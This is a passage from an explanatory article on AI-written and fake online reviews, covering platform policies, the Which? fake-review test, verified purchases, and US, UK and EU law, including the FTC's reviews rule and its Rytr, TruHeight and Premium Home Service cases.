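| Amazon | No specific rule | Allowed, according to a 2024 statement |
| Google Maps | No specific rule in its main policy | No specific rule in its main policy |
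| Google product ratings | Banned if AI "primarily" generated it | Not addressed |
| Yelp | Banned | Banned if the customer used an outside AI tool to write it |
| Tripadvisor | Banned | Banned if Tripadvisor identifies it as written by AI |
| Trustpilot | Allowed only for a genuine experience, according to a 2024 statement | Allowed, according to a 2024 statement |

Amazon's guidelines don't mention AI. They ban reviews in exchange for money or refunds, reviews of a competitor's product and reviews posted before delivery, whether a person or a machine writes them. Spokespeople for Amazon and Trustpilot told reporters in December 2024 that the companies allow AI-assisted reviews, but either company may have changed its position since.

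Google has different rules for reviews of places and products. Its *Maps user-generated content policy* requires posts to reflect real experiences and doesn't mention AI writing. Its *Product Ratings policies*, which cover reviews that other businesses supply to Google in a data feed, ban reviews "primarily generated" by AI and require the supplier to mark them as spam. The word "primarily" seems to allow customers to correct their grammar with AI, but it's unclear whether the ban covers a paragraph that a model writes from a customer's five notes.

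Yelp has the clearest ban on AI-written reviews. Reviewers must not use third-party AI tools to write their reviews, even if the experience was real. Of the about 22 million reviews submitted in 2025, Yelp's software filtered out nearly 500,000 that showed signs of AI writing. Yelp doesn't say how many of those came from honest customers, or how many were written without AI.

Tripadvisor bans AI-written reviews even though it believes most of them are honest. Foley told CNBC that most come from regular travellers who want to polish their writing, and called the idea that they are fake "one of the myths I love to bust". Tripadvisor (2025) removed 214,000 of them in 2024, to avoid what Foley called a "sea of sameness". This is a reasonable concern, since travellers learn very little from many polished reviews that all praise the friendly staff, but it concerns usefulness, not fraud. Foley left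 open the possibility that the policy will change. The travel site ebookers similarly requires reviews to be first-hand and not generated using AI.

A ban on AI writing is easier to enforce than a rule requiring real experience, because the site only has to decide how the customer wrote the review, not whether they stayed at the hotel. But the ban will probably catch mostly honest customers, since fraudsters can avoid detection with a humanizer or a fine-tuned model. Sherry He, a marketing professor at Michigan State University who has researched fake reviews, told reporters that platforms should focus on the behaviour of bad actors rather than discourage legitimate users from using AI.

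As a compromise, a site could ask customers to tick a box if a model helped, and show a label beside the review. Amazon's guidelines already require people with a stake in a product to say so in some kinds of post, but they don't require anyone to disclose AI assistance. Amazon also labels reviews of free products from its Vine programme. Yelp and Tripadvisor don't exempt reviews from their bans when the reviewer discloses AI use.

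Google's *3 updates that make contributing to Maps easier* describes a feature in which the company's Gemini models examine a customer's photos and suggest a caption, which the customer can edit or remove. A caption is much less than a review, and the customer still supplies the photos, but a platform that writes captions for its users will find it harder to treat AI wording as suspicious in itself. Yelp's ban mentions only third-party tools, so it would not prevent Yelp from offering its own.

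### Buying fake reviews to test the sites

The most informative outside test came before ChatGPT. The consumer group Which? invented a company called Gold Lion Labs and paid a broker, Xealme, for five-star reviews on Facebook, Google and Trustpilot, as The Star's *Online platforms failing to filter out fake reviews, says consumer group* reported in July 2022. Brokers' prices started at £4 a review, and Xealme claimed to have supplied nearly 16,000 reviews to 570 customers.

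Eleven reviews appeared on Facebook in one day, and 19 on Google within a week. Reviews on Trustpilot took longer, but after three weeks the company had 19 five-star reviews there and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two accounts had posted the same review in French, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

Which? then did by hand roughly what graph-based software does. It looked up the Facebook reviewers' other reviews and found 168 businesses that the same 19 profiles had rated. Every profile that reviewed Gold Lion Labs had also given five stars to one Mexican restaurant in Oregon. Facebook could presumably have found this pattern more easily, since it also had the accounts' login records.

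Some of the same profiles had attacked a sole trader. Eleven negative reviews took his Facebook rating from five stars to below three overnight. His customers reported the reviews, and Facebook replied that they didn't break its rules. A month after Which? raised the case, the reviews were still there.

The platforms differed more in their responses than in their defences. Facebook first removed 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported, and removed the rest only after more than a month and further pressure. Google said its policies require reviews to reflect real experiences and that it monitors for fraud around the clock. It had described its automatic and human checks to Which? the year before, when an investigation by Walsh (2021) found paid reviewers manipulating the ratings of nearly 50 businesses on Google. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes, restricted two of the businesses and sent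 a legal demand to the broker Xealme, which then stopped selling Trustpilot reviews.

The test used only one invented company and one broker, so it can't show what share of fakes each platform catches. Amazon wasn't included, and all the platforms have changed their systems since 2022. The test does show that fraudsters could succeed without good writing, because nobody stopped even a review whose text stated that it was fake. Walsh's later investigation, *Facebook fake review groups targeting Amazon, Google and Trustpilot*, quickly found 14 groups still trading reviews for free products or payment.

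No comparable published test seems to have used machine-written reviews. Researchers could run one fairly easily by posting equal numbers of human-written and machine-written fakes from similar accounts and seeing which ones the platform removed. Without such a test, it is hard for outsiders to judge a platform's claim that its systems can handle AI-written reviews.

### What a verified purchase proves

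If a convincing review costs almost nothing to write, the obvious remedy is to require reviewers to spend money. Requiring a verified purchase works well against flooding, because 200 fake reviews of a $50 toaster would need $10,000 of orders and the accounts to place them. Amazon also requires customers to have spent $50 by card in the past 12 months before they can post any review, even one without a verified mark.

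Sellers get round the mark by refunding real customers outside Amazon, so the payment doesn't appear in its records. Amazon's guidelines warn customers about messages that offer such refunds, and the company checks for inserts that offer rewards during warehouse inspections. Google has been asking some reviewers whether the business offered an incentive, according to a commenter quoted by PPC Land, but customers who want a refund have a good reason to say no.

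TechRadar reports a study in which 93% of the Amazon reviews suspected of being partly or fully AI-generated carried the verified mark. Refunded orders may help to explain this, but honest customers who use ChatGPT would also have the mark. The figure also means little unless we know how common the mark is among all Amazon reviews. It does show that readers can't use the mark to tell whether a person wrote the text.

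A verified-purchase mark doesn't show who the reviewer is. A forger who copies a well-known critic's name and photograph can buy a kettle and get the mark on a review that appears to be the critic's. The mark also doesn't prove that the buyer has used the kettle.

Requiring proof of purchase would also exclude many people with real experiences, such as someone who received the kettle as a gift, bought it in another shop, or paid a plumber in cash. Amazon lets such people post without the "Verified Purchase" mark if they meet its spending requirement, which excludes customers who buy very little. Tripadvisor explains in its *Content Integrity Policy*, an older statement, that it wants all 12 people in a restaurant party, for example, to have a voice, not just the one who paid. It therefore asks reviewers to certify that the experience was their own and doesn't seek outside proof.

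The case for checking is stronger for hotels than for cafés, because a hotel booking normally leaves a record. An optional mark is also fairer than a ban on unverified reviews, since the other 11 diners can still post. But if readers learn to trust only marked reviews, those diners will have little influence, and a refund broker's customers, who all have receipts, will have more.

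## What does the law forbid, and who is liable?

A platform can delete a fake review and close the account that posted it, but only legal action can make the business that bought it pay fines or damages. Misleading customers was illegal in many countries long before language models existed. Newer laws explicitly cover fake reviews, and some also apply to the brokers who supply them and the sites that publish them. Few of these laws depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

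### The business that buys or posts fakes

The main American law on fake reviews is the FTC's reviews rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC could already sue over fake reviews under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The rule lets the agency go straight to federal court and ask for civil penalties, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

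The FTC rule's provision on fake reviews covers falsehoods about whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It doesn't mention AI, but when the FTC announced the rule, it gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by people who don't exist. So a business that has a model write fifty reviews by invented customers breaks the rule fifty times, just as if it had written them itself. A real customer's AI-assisted review doesn't break the rule if the details are true.

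Whether a business must have known that a review was fake depends on what it did. The provision on fake reviews has no knowledge requirement for a business that wrote, created or sold one. A business that bought a review, or got it from employees or their close relatives, breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that the review was false. A hotel that pays an agency for fifty guest reviews by Friday probably should have known, even if it never asked how the agency would get them. But inviting all guests to post reviews doesn't make a hotel liable if one of them lies. The provision applies only to businesses, so it doesn't cover a private person who posts a spiteful, made-up review of a café.

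A business that breaks the rule can face civil penalties under the FTC Act only if it actually knew that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or if the circumstances imply that it knew.

The maximum civil penalty has been $53,088 per violation since 17 January 2025, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). It normally rises each year with inflation, but a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, therefore told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep their 2025 levels. He didn't name the FTC, but it was still quoting $53,088 in April 2026. If each review counts as one violation, fifty fakes could cost a business up to about $2.65 million.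 Courts can set a much lower penalty, and must consider how culpable the business was and what it can afford.

### What the FTC has done with the rule

The FTC made little use of the rule at first. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) names only one lawsuit, against a company called Growth Cave, that had alleged a breach by the end of 2025. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* reports that on 22 December 2025 the FTC announced it had sent warning letters to ten companies. FTC staff based the letters on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and stressed that the letters were not formal findings.

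The FTC removed the companies' names and the details of their conduct from the letter it published. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* describes the two examples that remain, neither of which involves AI: paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had no experience with the company.

The FTC alleged that AI wrote comments, but not reviews, in a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly help children grow taller. In April 2026, the agency alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. It also alleged that the company bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, which used chatbots like ChatGPT to post comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages, according to *Ad or Not*, an article by the watchdog Truth in Advertising. One of the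 founders complained to a contractor that the bots didn't sound like real people and that users were flagging them. TruHeight and its founders settled for a $4 million judgment, most of which the FTC will suspend once they have paid $750,000, because they can't afford the rest.

On 11 May 2026, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois filed a larger lawsuit against Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company that allegedly posed as thousands of local plumbers, electricians and heating firms. One firm's address was that of a doughnut shop. Customers who called a local number reached staff, usually overseas, who charged a fee and then looked for a contractor, but sometimes nobody came. The Justice Department says there were over 15,000 fake profiles on Google.

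According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), in or around January 2024 a "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical contractors that the company had invented in different parts of the country. Smith called one team after another "highly skilled", and one contractor's reply thanked "James" for the review. Other fake customers had email addresses at universities in Thailand and Kenya. Real customers left one-star reviews, but the fake reviews buried them. One woman posted a warning about a missed appointment and then saw new five-star reviews appear above it.

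The complaint doesn't mention AI. ChatGPT, then more than a year old, could have written Smith's smooth, rather empty praise, but so could a person with a template. The government doesn't have to find out which, because a review by a customer who doesn't exist breaks the rule either way. The number of cases that mention AI is therefore a poor guide to how many of the reviews were machine-written.

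Timing may matter more in this case, because Lance Smith's reviews, and most of the others that the complaint dates, are from before the rule took effect in late October 2024. The government can still challenge those reviews under Section 5, but it can't collect the rule's civil penalties for them. The penalties presumably depend on what it can prove about later reviews. It alleges that the company continued to post or buy fakes after receiving a formal demand for information in February 2024. Illinois is also asking for up to $50,000 per deceptive act under its own law, and up to $50,000 more if the act was meant to defraud. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar lawsuit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

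Two later cases include claims about reviews, but the accounts of them don't mention AI. In October 2026, a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC accuses the company of failing to provide that help and of deceptive review practices, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations about shipping times, the origin of its cotton and the authenticity of its reviews, according to D'Innocenzio's *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (2026). Shein admitted no liability, but the settlement prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews. Nobody has said how much of the money relates to reviews.

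Customers and competitors can't sue under the FTC's rule, so they have to rely on other laws. National Law Review notes that people have filed class actions over similar conduct under state law in Florida, California and Illinois.

### The company that makes the writing tool

The FTC has tried only once to hold a toolmaker responsible for AI-generated reviews, and it later reversed itself. Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature for producing customer reviews. On 25 September 2024, before the reviews rule took effect, the FTC published a complaint accusing Rytr of two violations of Section 5.

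The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory under which a company breaks the law by giving others the means to mislead the public. It alleged that the details Rytr's tool invented would almost certainly be false for any user who posted them. The FTC also charged that the service was unfair because it was likely to pollute the market with fake reviews. Subscribers on the unlimited plan could generate as many reviews as they liked, and the FTC argued that honest businesses could lose sales to those that posted fakes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*. The FTC saw little or no legitimate use for the feature.

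The FTC had records showing that some Rytr subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Its case summary, *In the Matter of RYTR LLC*, puts the number in the tens of thousands for some of them. Rytr settled under an order, approved on 16 December 2024, that banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the complaint and the order. Ferguson wrote that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, because somebody might use any of them in a false advertisement. He also warned that the FTC risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Both dissenters objected that the complaint did not connect the generated reviews to actual deception.

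Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, the day it announced the ten warning letters, the FTC withdrew the ban with Rytr's consent. Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners in office.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception in at least three situations: when it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when it sells something inherently deceptive, or when it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. According to the order, the complaint against Rytr alleged none of these. Rytr had supplied a tool, not finished advertising, and the complaint acknowledged that the tool could produce an editable first draft of an honest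 review. The complaint also never alleged that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone, or even that they had published the reviews.

The commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. They found no adequate allegation of injury and thought the earlier commission had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, added that it was wrong to condemn a technology merely because of how someone might use it, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026).

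In *The Growing AI Conundrum*, Truth in Advertising had defended the original case. It argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews, so the feature must exist mainly for people who want fakes. This is a reasonable guess about a tool that only writes reviews, but it is less convincing for Rytr, because someone who already subscribed for help with emails could also use it to describe a real hotel stay.

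The numbers are better evidence against Rytr's customers, since nobody has personal experience of thousands of products. But a marketing agency might generate thousands of drafts and post none, and the FTC didn't trace any to a real product page. The 2025 decision therefore rests partly on a gap in the evidence that a more thorough investigation might have filled. Ferguson's comparison with pencils also overlooks that Rytr's feature, unlike a pencil, allegedly invented details such as a quiet motor or a friendly waiter when the user had typed only a product name. Letting users edit the draft solves that problem only for those who do.

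No court ruled on the case, so a future commission could return to the 2024 view. For now, the maker of a general chatbot faces little risk of FTC action if a customer uses it to write fake reviews. A company that advertised undetectable five-star reviews to restaurant owners would face more risk, because it would have reason to know how the owners planned to use them.

### The platform that publishes the review

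American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users write. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's posts. The FTC's rule also exempts businesses that merely host reviews from its provisions on buying and procuring fakes. Google is not a defendant in the Premium Home Service case, although that company allegedly advertised through Google's search results and maps.

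Platforms are still liable for their own deception. The FTC took action against Sitejabber, a review platform that asked online shoppers for ratings at checkout, before they had received their products. The shoppers were real people who wrote their own comments, but Sitejabber allegedly used their ratings to inflate its clients' averages and review counts.

British law goes further. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans writing or commissioning fake reviews and offering services that help others to do so. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, so a site can break the law without writing or buying any. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

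This duty requires a site to take reasonable precautions, so a site with sound checks doesn't break the law just because one convincing fake gets through. What counts as reasonable presumably depends on the information a site has, so Amazon, with its sales and login records, should have to do more than a small shop with a comments page. The Act doesn't require sites to use a detector for AI writing, which would miss fakes written by people anyway.

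Before the Act took effect, the CMA spent several years investigating Google and Amazon under older consumer law. It ended both investigations by accepting undertakings, formal promises it can ask a court to enforce. In January 2025, Google agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews, put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that boost their ratings with fakes, and ban people who repeatedly post them. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to strengthen its checks and penalise businesses and reviewers, including with bans. Its undertaking also covers attaching one product's reviews to another. The CMA didn't have to prove that either company had broken the law, so the undertakings don't establish what a court would consider reasonable.

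European Union law has banned submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews since May 2022, when changes to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect. A site that shows reviews must tell shoppers whether and how it checks that the reviewers used or bought the product. If it claims that its reviews come from real customers, it must have taken reasonable steps to check. This is less strict than the British rule, because a site may check nothing as long as it says so. Under the Digital Services Act, however, a site that learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability.

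### Does AI text have to carry a label?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output in a form that software can recognise. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. A corrected spelling mistake therefore needs no mark, but a paragraph that a model writes from a hotel guest's five notes probably does.

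Under the Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. Developers of systems already on the market may have longer to add the marks, because the European Commission proposed a delay for them in November 2025.

The duty to tell readers about AI writing is much narrower. It applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty is unlikely to cover a review of a kettle. The Act also puts no such duty on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which would cover most honest reviewers.

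Article 50 could therefore help a review site find machine-written text, but it won't show shoppers a label. Like other watermarks, the marks would mostly flag reviews by honest customers, who have no reason to avoid them.

### The person whose name or style the forger uses

Most of these laws protect shoppers and honest competitors. In the Premium Home Service case, the company allegedly used photographs of a North Carolina professor and a former executive in Virginia for reviewers it called "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis". The government is seeking penalties and customer compensation, but nothing for the professor or the executive.

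The FTC's reviews rule covers a business that posts a forged review under a real critic's name. Although the critic exists, the review misrepresents their experience if they never ate at the restaurant or if it praises a meal they hated. But only the government can enforce the rule, and it may never take up a case about one review.

The FTC has a separate rule against impersonation, in force since April 2024, which bans falsely posing as a business or a government agency. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to cover impersonating individuals, and asked whether it should also cover suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their products to impersonate people. The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted the extension. A critic who trades as a company might be able to use the existing rule, but an ordinary reviewer can't.

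Criminal law may also apply. Breaking into somebody's account is a crime in most countries, whatever the intruder posts there. Identity theft laws mainly target people who use stolen details for fraud or another crime, so they fit a copied review profile less well. Some American states have laws that fit better. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and the victim can also sue. That law may well cover a forger who signs a critic's name to lure diners to a bad restaurant.

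Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their identity. They vary between American states, but typically cover a person's name and likeness, and sometimes their voice. Using a food critic's name and photograph to praise a restaurant that paid for the review is close to an unauthorised advertisement, so these rights suit that kind of forgery well. They fit less well when a rival uses the critic's name to attack the restaurant, since the review isn't obviously selling anything.

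Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Falsely attributing a review to someone can do this, but most forged reviews, such as one praising the soup, are too bland to harm the supposed author. A critic known for refusing free meals would have a stronger case over a forged review that thanked the chef for one. The restaurant could also sue over a forged complaint that contains false statements of fact, but it would have to sue the forger, not the critic.

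British copyright law gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them, which fits forged reviews unusually well. The politician and diarist Alan Clark used this right in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had published parodies of his diaries under his name and photograph. The court accepted that parody was lawful but found that many readers would think Clark had written the columns. A short review might not count as a literary work, but a critic's 700-word account of a restaurant probably would.

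European data protection law can apply earlier, when a company collects a reviewer's name, photograph and signed reviews to imitate that person. These are personal data, so the company needs a lawful reason to collect them, and it is hard to see what reason would justify forgery. The reviewer can demand that a site correct or erase false information about them and can claim compensation for harm. The law's exemption for purely personal or household activities doesn't cover forging reviews for a client.

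All these claims require somebody to sue or prosecute. The forger may use a false name and live abroad, and a lawyer may cost far more than the harm from one review. For most reviewers, reporting the forgery to the platform will be faster, if the platform believes them.

None of these laws clearly gives a reviewer control over a writing style. Copyright protects particular wording but not habits such as writing short sentences or making jokes. Several of the Gemini imitations in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment repeated the reviewers' sentences almost word for word, and publishing enough of that text could infringe copyright. A model that learned the style without copying the sentences would produce a better forgery with less copyright risk.

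Singers have somewhat more protection. Bette Midler won a case against Ford in 1988, after its advertising agency hired someone to imitate her singing in a commercial. That case concerned the sound of a famous voice, and courts have not established a similar right for prose. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended new protection against digital copies of people's voices and appearance, but advised against including artistic style. This caution is reasonable because many people write in similar ways, and a right to a style would let one reviewer silence others. The lack of such a right mattered less when few people could imitate a style well.

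If a forger has a model imitate a well-known critic's style and posts the review under the pseudonym "Eager Elf", the critic has almost no legal claim, even though followers may find the review familiar and trust it a little more. Several of these laws could apply if the forger instead signed a review with the critic's name, even if it was clumsy and sounded nothing like the critic.
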